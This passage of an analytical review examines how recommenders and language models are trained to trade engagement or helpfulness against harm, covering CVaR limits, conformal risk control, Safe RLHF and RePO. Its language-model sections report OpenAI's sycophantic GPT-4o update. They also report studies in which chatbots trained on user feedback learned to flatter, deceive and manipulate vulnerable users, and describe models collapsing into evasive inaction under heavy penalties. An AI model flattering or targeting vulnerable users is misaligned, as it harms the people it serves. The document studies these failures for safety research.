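| Average harm over all users | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average harm for the worst-off quarter of users | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Average harm of the worst quarter of posts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harm of the worst single post | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two feeds differ only in the second row. A limit of 0.4 on each post would rule out both and leave the all-calm feed, which has an engagement of 6.

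### Limiting harm to the worst-off users

The second row is an example of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) defines it as the average outcome among the worst τ percent of cases. At τ = 100 it is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches zero it approaches the worst case. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Singh and colleagues (2020) used CVaR in a recommender to control the health risk to users.

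The designer has to decide what counts as a case. If each case is a post, the limit doesn't distinguish the spread feed from the concentrated one, as the third row shows. To distinguish them, the designer has to total the harm for each user before applying the limit.

A tail limit can reduce engagement when users differ. In the earlier example, where provocative posts engage one half of users more than the other, an average limit of 0.4 allowed engagement of 7.5, with harm of 0.6 for the more engaged half. Suppose the limit of 0.4 applies instead to the half of users with the most harm. The best policy then shows provocative posts to everyone a quarter of the time, and engagement falls to 7. Average harm is still 0.4, so the tail limit spreads the harm more evenly without reducing it.

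Guarantees for this approach are limited. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* presents an algorithm that learns at a near-optimal rate, but only for problems small enough to store as tables. It also maximises the tail of the reward instead of keeping a harm signal under a limit. The tail is hard to measure in a feed, too. With τ = 5, only one user in twenty contributes to the estimate. If the harm signal is reports, those are the users who report most, who may not be the ones harmed most.

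### Limiting the unwanted share of a list

De Toni and colleagues limit the share of recommended items that a user would flag as unwanted. Their method, *conformal risk control*, works on top of any trained recommender. It keeps only items whose score is above a threshold, and sets that threshold on a held-out group of n users whose flags are known. If R is the average flagged share in that group, the threshold must be high enough that

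(nR + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next user flags everything.

The expected flagged share for a new user is then at most α, however bad the scores are, though worse scores make the method remove more. Even if nobody in the held-out group flags anything, the left side of the formula is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 held-out users.

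The guarantee assumes that new users resemble the held-out ones, which may stop being true as tastes or videos change. It also assumes that the flagged share never rises when the threshold rises. The paper argues that removing items can't increase the share, but removing an acceptable item does. In the paper's own example, the ranker gives one video a score of 5 and three others a score of 1. The example works only if the top-scoring video is the unwanted one. A threshold of 3 then removes the three good videos and raises the unwanted share from 25 to 100 percent. The standard fix, which the paper mentions in a footnote, is to judge each threshold by the worst result at that threshold or any stricter one. With this fix, only a threshold above 5 meets a limit of 10 percent, and it leaves nothing to recommend.

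To avoid empty lists, they fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched and not flagged. This adds a third assumption, that users won't flag such a video the second time. The assumption is nearly true on Kuaishou, where users newly flagged 0.11 percent of repeated videos, but these few flags were enough to push harm over the limit in tests. Repeating only videos that the user had watched for some time at the first showing brought harm back within the limit.

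The experiments used KuaiRand data with 5,657 users, lists of 20 videos and four scoring models. The measured reduction in unwanted videos met or exceeded every target. Removing videos sharply lowered the ranking quality, as measured by how near the top relevant videos appeared. Replacing them lowered it less. Both versions missed more of the relevant videos than the unfiltered lists did, and eliminating unwanted videos completely meant removing or replacing every recommendation. Because these are measures of offline accuracy, they don't show the effect on watch time or how much a feed full of repeats might bore people.

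The guarantee is an average over users, so it doesn't protect the unlucky quarter in the concentrated feed. De Toni and colleagues found that people who flag a lot strongly influence the common threshold, and that people who flag little lose more videos than their own limit requires. They suggest setting a separate threshold for each user who has enough data, but this would be difficult for most people. The median user in their analysis watched 4,623 videos in a month, or about 231 lists of 20, which can't support a limit below 1/232, or 0.43 percent. About 60 percent of these users already flag fewer than 0.1 percent of videos, which is below that limit.

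### Limiting harm relative to an alternative

The methods above count bad outcomes whether or not the recommender caused them. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines an action as harming a person if it leaves them worse off than a reference action would have. The *harm rate* is the probability that an action does this among people in the same state.

The paper illustrates the idea with four patients who each choose between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but it is worse than medication in half the cases. Surgery the first time and medication the second gives 29 and is worse in only a quarter of the cases.

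Nobody can observe what both actions would have done to the same person, so the harm rate has to rest on an assumption. Besides requiring that the data record everything that influenced both the choice of action and its outcome, the method assumes a correlation ρ between a person's two possible outcomes. If the outcomes follow bell curves, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r) / σ), with σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′,

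where r and s are the mean and standard deviation under the action, r′ and s′ are the same for the reference action, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose that provocative posts raise the average user's satisfaction by 1 compared with calm ones, and that satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. The harm rate is 36 percent if ρ = 0, 31 percent if ρ = 0.5 and 13 percent if ρ = 0.9. All three values of ρ fit the same data, because ρ cannot be estimated from any data. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. A recommender would also need a measure of satisfaction, because if the outcome were watch time, "harm" would mean only that the user watched less.

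Despite its name, the method uses a fixed penalty weight, β, and the reward is the outcome minus β times the harm rate. The paper proves that, given enough data and several technical conditions, the learned policy's total harm will be close to that of the best policy for this reward. It doesn't prove that harm will be below a level chosen in advance. It also shows that for each β there is a harm limit that gives the same policy. But a designer starts with the limit, and the two-post feed shows that there may be no β that singles out the best policy under that limit.

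No recommender was part of the tests. The largest used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible treatments.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Ignoring harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| β = 3, ρ = 0 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| β = 7, ρ = 0 | 5.095 | 0.065 |
| β = 3, ρ = 1 | 5.701 | 0.130 |
| β = 7, ρ = 1 | 5.066 | 0.077 |

With ρ = 0, a weight of β = 3 cut harm by more than half and lowered the outcome by 12 percent. The result changed gradually with β, without the jump seen in the two-post feed. The check on ρ looks incomplete. The policy that ignores harm has a harm rate of 0.268 for every ρ, although the formula makes that rate depend on ρ. This suggests that the value of ρ changed in training but not when harm was measured.

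### Withholding items that may leave the user worse off

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies a limit to each recommendation separately. The recommender suggests places to go after work, and a trip's utility is the enjoyment minus the cost of getting there. One filter passes a place only if the trip's utility is non-negative with probability at least α. The other passes it only if the expected regret, the shortfall from the user's best available option, is at most a tolerance ε. The recommender then uses the usual engagement score to rank the places that pass. If none pass, it suggests nothing and the user chooses alone.

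These filters apply to each user and place separately, so good trips for some people can't offset bad ones for others. But because they restrict estimated outcomes rather than actual ones, they protect a person only as well as the recommender estimates that person's tastes and travel costs.

They were tested on 250 simulated travellers over 60 days, and the results were averaged over five runs. "Harmed" means that the recommended trip turned out worse than the trip the same traveller took in a matching run without a recommender.

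| Recommender | Average utility | Trips with negative utility | Recommendation withheld | Travellers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
| Probability filter, α = 0.3 | 0.214 | 25.6% | 56.3% | 31.4% |
| Probability filter, α = 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 32.2% |
| Regret filter, ε = 0.94 | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
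| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 27.8% |

The filters clearly helped, though less than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, filtering closes about two-thirds of the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge, but the best filter closes 53 percent. The summary also reports that the share of travellers harmed fell by roughly 30 percent, while the table implies 21 percent. The simulation doesn't measure engagement directly. The closest measure is how often the recommender makes any recommendation, which fell from 67 percent of opportunities to 55 percent with the regret filter and 38 percent with the stricter probability filter.

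At α = 0.9 and above, the probability filter withheld every recommendation. This is a corner policy, and it has zero harm only if the harm signal excludes what people do next. Here, travellers who chose for themselves had bad trips more often than those who used any of the recommenders. The film recommender in the previous section had the same problem, since users who found nothing to click on looked elsewhere.

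Uğurel and Yabe prove that, under certain assumptions, average utility has a single peak as the filter becomes stricter, so some threshold between the extremes is best. Their simulation shows two peaks, at 0.3 and 0.6, but with only five runs, that may be noise. Either way, a platform would have to find the best threshold by experiment, and it would need to measure how satisfied people were with what they did, which clicks don't show.

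### No direct comparison of the three formulations

None of these studies compares a weighted sum, normalised terms and a hard limit on the same engagement and harm signals. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) proposes a similar comparison for mental-health support but reports no results. An agent would choose which kind of support to offer simulated users who vary in emotional readiness. The plan is to compare a fixed set of rules with three agents: one rewarded only for engagement, one with an added emotional penalty, and one with a limit on emotional and ethical harm.

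Running the experiment as planned would not settle the question. It includes no version with normalised terms, and the constrained agent's reward already contains a fixed penalty for safety violations, so any advantage it showed could come from the penalty, the limit or both. Kuaishou's offline test is the nearest completed comparison, since it applies several methods to the same views and includes a harm signal. But none of those methods enforces a stated limit on hate, and the one large improvement in the test's weighted sum came from estimating the responses separately.

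## Language models trained on audience reactions

A language model writes its own text, whereas the recommenders described so far choose among existing items. Training can therefore steer the model towards any wording that raises approval, including wording nobody thought to test. In this kind of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely.

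A reward that combines approval with penalties can fail in either direction. Suppose that a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the model can flatter the user, give a candid assessment or dodge the question. With invented numbers, the scores at three penalty weights are:

| Reply | Approval | Penalty units | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
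| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.70 |
| Candid | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Evasive | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The candid reply gets the highest reward for any w between 0.67 and 3. Flattery gets the highest reward below that range, and evasion does above it. Raising the weight on approval has the same effect as lowering w, because only the ratio of the two weights matters.

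### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users even when this did them no good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

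That account appeared on 2 May. OpenAI had published a shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, earlier the same week, and Willison (2025) had criticised it on his blog as "relatively thin".

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI writes that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. That describes some kind of weighted combination, but OpenAI has not published the formula or the weights.

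The April update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The business-plan example shows how changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. At w = 1, the candid reply leads by 0.10. If three changes each add 0.2 to the weight on approval, the candid reply still leads after any two of them, by 0.88 to 0.86, but flattery leads after all three, by 1.04 to 1.02. Testing each change alone would not reveal the problem, even though their effects just add.

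The shorter account instead emphasizes too much attention to short-term feedback, which is compatible with the other explanation. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about a single reply, and a user who clicks it after being encouraged to quit a job has no natural way to withdraw it when their savings run out.

### What the tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the new version.

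The metrics in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to raise a metric will tend to do well on a test of that metric, so a good result could not show why users approved without an independent measure. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, which was visible only because accuracy was measured separately. OpenAI's pre-release tests had no separate measure of sycophancy.

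Some of OpenAI's expert testers did warn that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed these impressions against test users' positive reactions, launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

The two accounts mix observations with guesses about the cause:

| Claim | Support that OpenAI gives |
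|---|---|
| The update added a thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal | A direct statement about its own training |
| The new version was more sycophantic | Observation after release, with no published measurements |
| User feedback can favour agreeable replies | A general statement, with no data |
| The changes together weakened the primary signal | A belief, from what OpenAI calls an early assessment |
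| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Some individual cases, but no evidence of a broad effect |

The thumbs signal is a plausible main cause, but the rollback doesn't establish this because it removed all the changes at once. OpenAI could have isolated the signal's effect by retraining the model without it and comparing the two versions, but neither account reports such a test.

OpenAI announced two kinds of remedy. In the shorter account, it promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training and to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy. This keeps the weighted sum but adjusts it. In the longer account, it promises to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. A launch block works like a constraint, but OpenAI gives no numerical limit, and the check applies to the finished model, so training will keep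 producing models that fail it if the reward still favours flattery.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on user feedback can give a model worse habits than flattery. They trained chatbots on simulated binary feedback, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some of the simulated users were *gameable*, meaning they approved of replies that felt good at once but would hurt them later. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) summarise and build on this work in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*.

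Eshuijs and colleagues describe three of the settings. In the first, the chatbot acts as a life coach for people with problems such as a temptation to use drugs, and a gameable user is looking for permission. In the second, a general-purpose chatbot advises people who are considering something harmful for the first time. In the third, users ask about politics and prefer answers that match their own views.

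The trained models reliably became sycophantic, manipulative and deceptive, even when only a few users were gameable, because they learned to identify those users and treat them differently. A user who showed no signs of being gameable could have had a sensible conversation with such a chatbot.

Selective behaviour like this can satisfy a limit on average harm, as the concentrated feed in the previous section did. The designer could find the users harmed by that feed by totalling each person's harm, but here the harmed users are the ones who click thumbs-up, so their ratings don't reveal the harm. Random tests can miss them too. If one user in 100 is gameable, a test on 100 randomly chosen users has a 37 percent chance of including none.

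An obvious countermeasure is a veto, in which a second model screens conversations and removes the harmful ones before training. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the harmful behaviour in the 2024 experiments persisted even with mitigations such as safety filtering of the data. One possible reason is how those experiments selected their training data. Each round collected 160 conversations but trained only on the ten with the highest rewards and the ten with the lowest. Suppose eight of the 160 are harmful and all eight earn top rewards. A veto that catches six of them leaves two among 154 conversations, or 1.3 percent. But those two are still among the ten with the highest rewards, so harmful conversations make up 20 percent of what the model learns to imitate.

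### When safety training holds

Eshuijs and colleagues asked why some models resist this pressure. They trained 11 language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in the three settings. A language model played the users, half of whom were gameable, and scored how satisfied each would be. A different language model rated the replies for harm from 1 to 10. The main measure was the harm gap, the difference in average harm rating between replies to gameable users and replies to other users, taken at its highest point during training.

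The table shows how this gap correlated with the models' size and with their scores on general ability tests. A correlation of 1 means the larger or more capable model always had the larger gap, and −1 means it always had the smaller one.

| Setting | Correlation with size | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Life coach | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| General advice | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Politics | +0.72 | +0.76 |

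Larger models did less harm as life coaches and more harm in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general-advice setting step by step until it resembled the life-coach one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. The correlations came close to those in the life-coach setting only after two more changes: stating explicitly which users were vulnerable, and making both groups write in the same style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution but are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

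Size alone did not prevent harmful targeting in the life-coach models. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training developed gaps about as large as those of the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of similar size showed little or no harmful targeting. The paper attributes this to the training method, GRPO, which compares several of the model's own replies to the same prompt and so can reinforce only behaviour that the model already sometimes produces.

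Such a buffer can be strong in an experiment of this size. Each run produced 3,000 replies, half of them to gameable users. If a model starts out giving harmful encouragement in one reply in 100, training will include about 15 examples. If the rate is one in 10,000, there is an 86 percent chance that the run will contain none. But training on a million conversations would produce about 100 examples at that lower rate, so a result from a short run may not carry over to a long one.

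Early checks would not have revealed which models were at risk. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no harm gap as life coaches. The 4-billion model stayed safe for the first half of training, but then its gap rose sharply and overtook those of the two smaller models. Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers checked did not predict the outcome. A sycophancy benchmark predicted it strongly in the general-advice setting, but not in the life-coach setting.

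The reward did not require any model to do harm. In the two advice settings, replies that asked the user a question received higher rewards, and the larger life-coach models reached high rewards with much less harm than the small ones. Reducing harm therefore did not require giving up much approval, but some models still behaved harmfully. This resembles the result for the film recommenders of Chee and colleagues, where a better policy existed but ordinary training did not find it.

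These findings come from simulated users. The model that rated harm agreed with three human raters about as well as they agreed with one another, although its ratings of harm were lower than theirs. The model that supplied the reward agreed poorly with a second model doing the same job. Eshuijs and colleagues trained only with GRPO. They suggest that other methods bypass the safety buffer, which fits the 2024 results, but they infer this from how those methods choose their data.

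### Stacked penalties in a model that writes posts

Too much penalty causes the opposite failure. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. They scored existing posts by

9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes,

and subtracted the average score of the author's recent posts, so that famous accounts had no advantage. A post with 2 reposts, 3 replies and 10 likes gets 40. If its author usually gets 25, the corrected score is 15.

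During training, the system scored each of the model's posts by comparing it with old posts, without any reactions from Bluesky users. For each old post, it multiplied the similarity in meaning between the two posts by the old post's success, rated from 0 to 1, and used the highest product as the reward. A new post with a similarity of 0.7 to an old post with a success of 0.6 would earn at least 0.42. Typical rewards ranged from 0.1 to 0.8.

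Krishnan and Evans then subtracted penalties for bad writing. These penalties don't measure harm to readers, but a harm signal would enter the reward in the same way.

| Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Copying the prompt | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Posts for the same article too alike | 0.1 |
| Repeated phrases within a post | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Other repetitive patterns | 0.2 |
| Empty reply | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.85 to 1.0 |

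Each penalty is small compared with a good reward, but together they exceed 0.8, the highest typical reward. Krishnan and Evans report that the model came to avoid penalties instead of seeking rewards. It first repeated its prompts, then its standing instructions, and then any familiar text.

Some of the penalties were added in response to earlier failures. In one run of 347 steps, the posts were varied for the first 80 steps, but after about step 100 the model wrote eight identical posts for each article, containing little more than the article's title and a link. The training method compares each post's reward with the average for its group of eight, so eight equal rewards produce no update. The method therefore can't move the model away from identical posts once it starts writing them, though it doesn't push the model towards them either.

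The remedy was the penalty for posts that are too alike. This penalty can work only while some of the posts differ. If all eight are identical, each loses 0.1, and subtracting the average cancels the penalty. The model next began repeating phrases within a single post, which led to the repetition penalties.

Krishnan and Evans attribute the echoing to the fact that any creative attempt risked several penalties, which made copying simple text the safest choice. This explanation is incomplete, since copying the prompt was also penalized. They also blame the standing instructions, which the model had seen in the same words throughout training. To fix the problem, they cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent and rewrote the instructions as a short command. Because they did not test the two changes separately, it is unclear how much the smaller penalties contributed. The evidence that the final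 system writes better posts comes from six test prompts, and they describe it as preliminary.

### How large the penalties were

The paper gives conflicting figures for the maximum total penalty. One passage describes the penalties in the table as the original set, with a maximum of 0.85, but other passages give 2.8 as the original maximum and 0.85 as the reduced one. A sample configuration lists penalties that add up to 0.85 but gives the maximum as 0.65.

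The figure of 2.8 fits the rest of the account best. Going from 2.8 to 0.85 is a cut of 70 percent, which is within the reported range, whereas a cut in that range from 0.85 would leave 0.21 to 0.34. The table therefore probably shows the reduced penalties, which would make the ones that caused the echoing about three times as large. The 0.65 may leave out the penalty for an empty reply, since an empty reply can't also repeat itself, but the paper doesn't explain it.

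Krishnan and Evans conclude from this experience that, as a rule of thumb, the maximum sum of penalties should not exceed half of a typical positive reward. The middle of their reward range is 0.45, so the limit would be about 0.23. Their own recommended maximum, whether it is 0.65 or 0.85, exceeds that limit and even exceeds 0.4, which is half of the highest reward. They based the rule on their work with one small model and did not test it against other ratios.

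A limit on the maximum also doesn't account for how often the penalties apply. Suppose a creative post earns 0.50 if it has no faults, while a bland post always earns 0.35. The creative post is worth trying only if the chance of a penalty, multiplied by the penalty's size, is below 0.15.

| Total penalty | Highest chance of a penalty at which creativity pays |
|---|---|
| 0.225 | 67% |
| 0.85 | 18% |
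| 2.8 | 5% |

A model that rarely makes mistakes could avoid becoming bland even under the largest of these penalties, but one that makes mistakes in one post out of five would already become bland at a penalty of 0.85.

### A penalty without a task reward

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tested the extreme case, in which a penalty is the only signal. They are interested in agents that make phone calls for people, for example to a bank about a disputed bill. A reward for settling the dispute does not discourage calls outside business hours, so they add a penalty for such actions. Experiments with real calls would be slow and risky, so they used substitutes such as computer administration and mathematical proofs.

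In the most controlled test, Li and Shi trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write proofs for a program that checks every step. They used five different training signals, with three runs each. Three of the signals contained only rewards, for valid steps or for progress towards a proof, and the model kept succeeding in every run. When the signal contained only a penalty for invalid steps, the model's success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. This *inaction trap*, as Li and Shi call it, is the empty-feed corner policy, which the model reached through training alone.

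The fifth signal combined the penalty with a reward for progress. Training with it collapsed in two runs and reached full success in the third, so adding some positive reward does not always prevent collapse. None of the five signals listed in the paper combines a penalty with a plain reward for finished proofs, so the evidence for that combination comes from other tasks.

The trap can persist even when there is a task reward. Suppose an attempt takes five steps, each step has a 30 percent chance of an error, and each error carries a penalty of 0.1. The expected penalty is then 0.15. If success earns a reward of 1, an attempt is worth making only when its chance of success is above 15 percent. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time would get a higher expected reward by not trying, even though a more skilled model would do well under the same reward. Comparing attempts within a group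 makes this worse, because when every attempt fails, they all get the same task reward and only the penalty separates them.

Li and Shi propose four design rules:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, such as a call outside business hours. A penalty for failing to make progress is cheapest to avoid by doing nothing.
2. Keep the task reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a reward for the permitted alternative, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an account.
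4. Make sure that the model tries the permitted action early in training, if necessary by showing it a few examples, and choose a target that is hard to fake.

They followed these rules on a benchmark of command-line tasks, where the penalty applied to destructive commands such as deleting a database. With a model of 4 billion parameters and five runs per method, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Success was 9.7 percent with the penalty and 12.2 percent without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The agent took about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of four, so it did not become passive. The authors acknowledge that, because success was low either way, these results give little evidence of how much the penalty would lower the success rate of an agent that usually succeeds.

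A checkable rule can still be the wrong one. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before acting led the agent to avoid risky actions altogether, and it fell into the inaction trap within a few rounds. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a booking before changing it, prevented this but did no better on average than the task reward alone, because working out what the customer wanted remained difficult.

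The fourth rule matters most for harm signals, because a harm classifier is a learned judge and not a checkable rule. Li and Shi compared penalties from a learned judge with penalties from a checkable rule in a customer-service task. The judge, a copy of the model in training, caught every violation, and about 6 percent of its alarms were false. Violations averaged 0.38 per attempt with the checkable rule and 0.94 with the judge, and no model trained with the judge succeeded at the task.

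The paper calls the rule decisive in every run, but its success rate was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. Runs of this kind vary a lot. In an earlier trial of a different reward, Li and Shi saw training speed up 2.4 times, but the effect reversed when they repeated the run with identical settings. The comparison is a reason to test a harm classifier inside the training loop before trusting it as a penalty, but it does not show that learned judges always fail there.

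## Helpfulness and harmlessness in language models

Some of the most direct comparisons of learned multipliers with fixed weights come from training chatbots to be helpful without doing harm. Helpfulness takes the place of engagement, and the harm signal is another model's score of each answer.

A chatbot's helpfulness can conflict with its harmlessness, much as a feed's engagement can conflict with avoiding harm. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, the most helpful answer is also the most harmful. A chatbot can always avoid harm by refusing to answer, as a feed can by showing nothing.

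The analogy doesn't extend to what the scores measure. Paid annotators decide which of two answers is more helpful, and their choice doesn't depend on how long anyone used the chatbot or whether they came back the next day. Harm scores are also far more frequent than harm reports in a feed, because every answer gets a score, whereas perhaps one view in thousands draws a report. Most of these experiments score single answers, so they can't detect changes in users' habits. The experiments are good evidence of how training behaves when two scores conflict, but weak evidence of what would happen in a feed.

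### Separate scores for help and harm

Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which scores answers with a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. If people weigh help against harm in a single choice, the reward model learns a weighting of the two that nobody chose.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers once on each quality. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference.

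A reward model R learned from the first ranking and a cost model C from the second. Both use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people rank answer a above answer b is

1 / (1 + exp(score of b − score of a)).

A 2-point lead in score means an 88 percent chance of being ranked higher in a comparison. Because this chance depends only on the difference between scores, rankings alone can't determine which score separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues therefore added a term to the cost model's training that pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

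They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, they settled for a limit on the average:

maximise average R subject to average C ≤ d.

A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The Lagrangian method adjusts the multiplier using a moving average of the cost.

"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. From the second round on, the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. According to human annotators, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to beating the original model about 89 and 80 percent of the time.

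### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also trained models on the weighted sum R − wC, which they call reward shaping, with seven values of w. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, compared these models' answers with the original model's.

| Penalty weight | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | Helpfulness improved at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 and 2 | Smaller improvements than with the learned multiplier |
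| 5, 10 and 100 | Harmlessness improved at the expense of helpfulness |

Five of the seven weights gave one-sided results, which fits with corner policies. But the balance shifted at a weight somewhere between 0.5 and 5, and the experiment included only two weights in that tenfold range. A finer search might have found a weight that matched the learned multiplier.

Another possible reason the largest weights did badly is that at w = 100 the combined reward is far larger than R alone, so a KL penalty of unchanged strength restrains the model much less. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, divides the combined objective by 1 + λ to keep its scale steady as the multiplier λ changes. The fixed-weight formula has no such correction.

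Safe RLHF's advantage comes from its cost model as well as its multiplier. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less.

### Limits on the scores that training raises

A helpfulness score can stop reflecting quality if training pushes it too high. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) address this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by limiting the components of the reward itself.

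They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as informing or asking a question. Their measure of true quality was an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety, with no human ratings.

They define a score's *proxy point* as the value beyond which higher scores go with lower quality. To find it, they trained the model on one score at a time, without a KL penalty, and tracked quality. For both scores, quality first rose and then fell.

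These separate points can mislead when the scores are correlated. As an invented example, suppose that quality is

6(x + y) − x² − y² − xy,

and that training on either score raises the other half as fast. Training on x alone gives the best quality at x = 2.57, and training on y alone gives it at y = 2.57. But a model that reaches 2.57 on both has a quality of 11.0, whereas one that stops at 2 on both has 12.0. Moskovitz and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a surface to the quality measured at different combinations of the two scores. Its peak differed from the pair of separate proxy points, and using the peak as the target gave better results.

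Their best method makes staying close to the original model the main objective and requires each score to equal its target. The multipliers can be negative, so training pushes a score back down if it exceeds its target. A version that required each score to be at least its target did nearly as well, although the intent score drifted above its target. Maximising the weighted sum with the targets as upper limits did worse, which they attribute to instability.

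This test of fixed weights is fairer than the one in Safe RLHF because the baseline used the best weights from ten runs, the same number needed to find the proxy points. The two best constrained methods still achieved higher quality, and the one with exact targets was also more stable when training lasted three times as long.

Setting the targets 10 percent too high or too low reduced quality, and finding them requires some measurement of true quality. In another experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues searched for the targets during a single training run, which saved a lot of computation. They caution that the range of possible targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

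The equivalent in a feed would be a watch-time target, set at the point where more viewing no longer goes with higher satisfaction. A designer would need regular satisfaction surveys to find that point. One small model with two scores is also weak evidence that the approach would work in a feed.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost has the same weakness in a chatbot as in the concentrated feed. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

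To test this, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit didn't make the model safer. Since it already met the limit, nothing caused the multiplier to rise.

RePO instead sets a limit for every answer. It penalises each one by λ × max(C, 0), so very safe answers cannot offset harmful ones. The weight λ rises, up to a maximum, whenever a batch contains an unsafe answer, and it never falls. If unsafe answers keep appearing, λ reaches that maximum, and RePO then penalises unsafe answers with a fixed weight.

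| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
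| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
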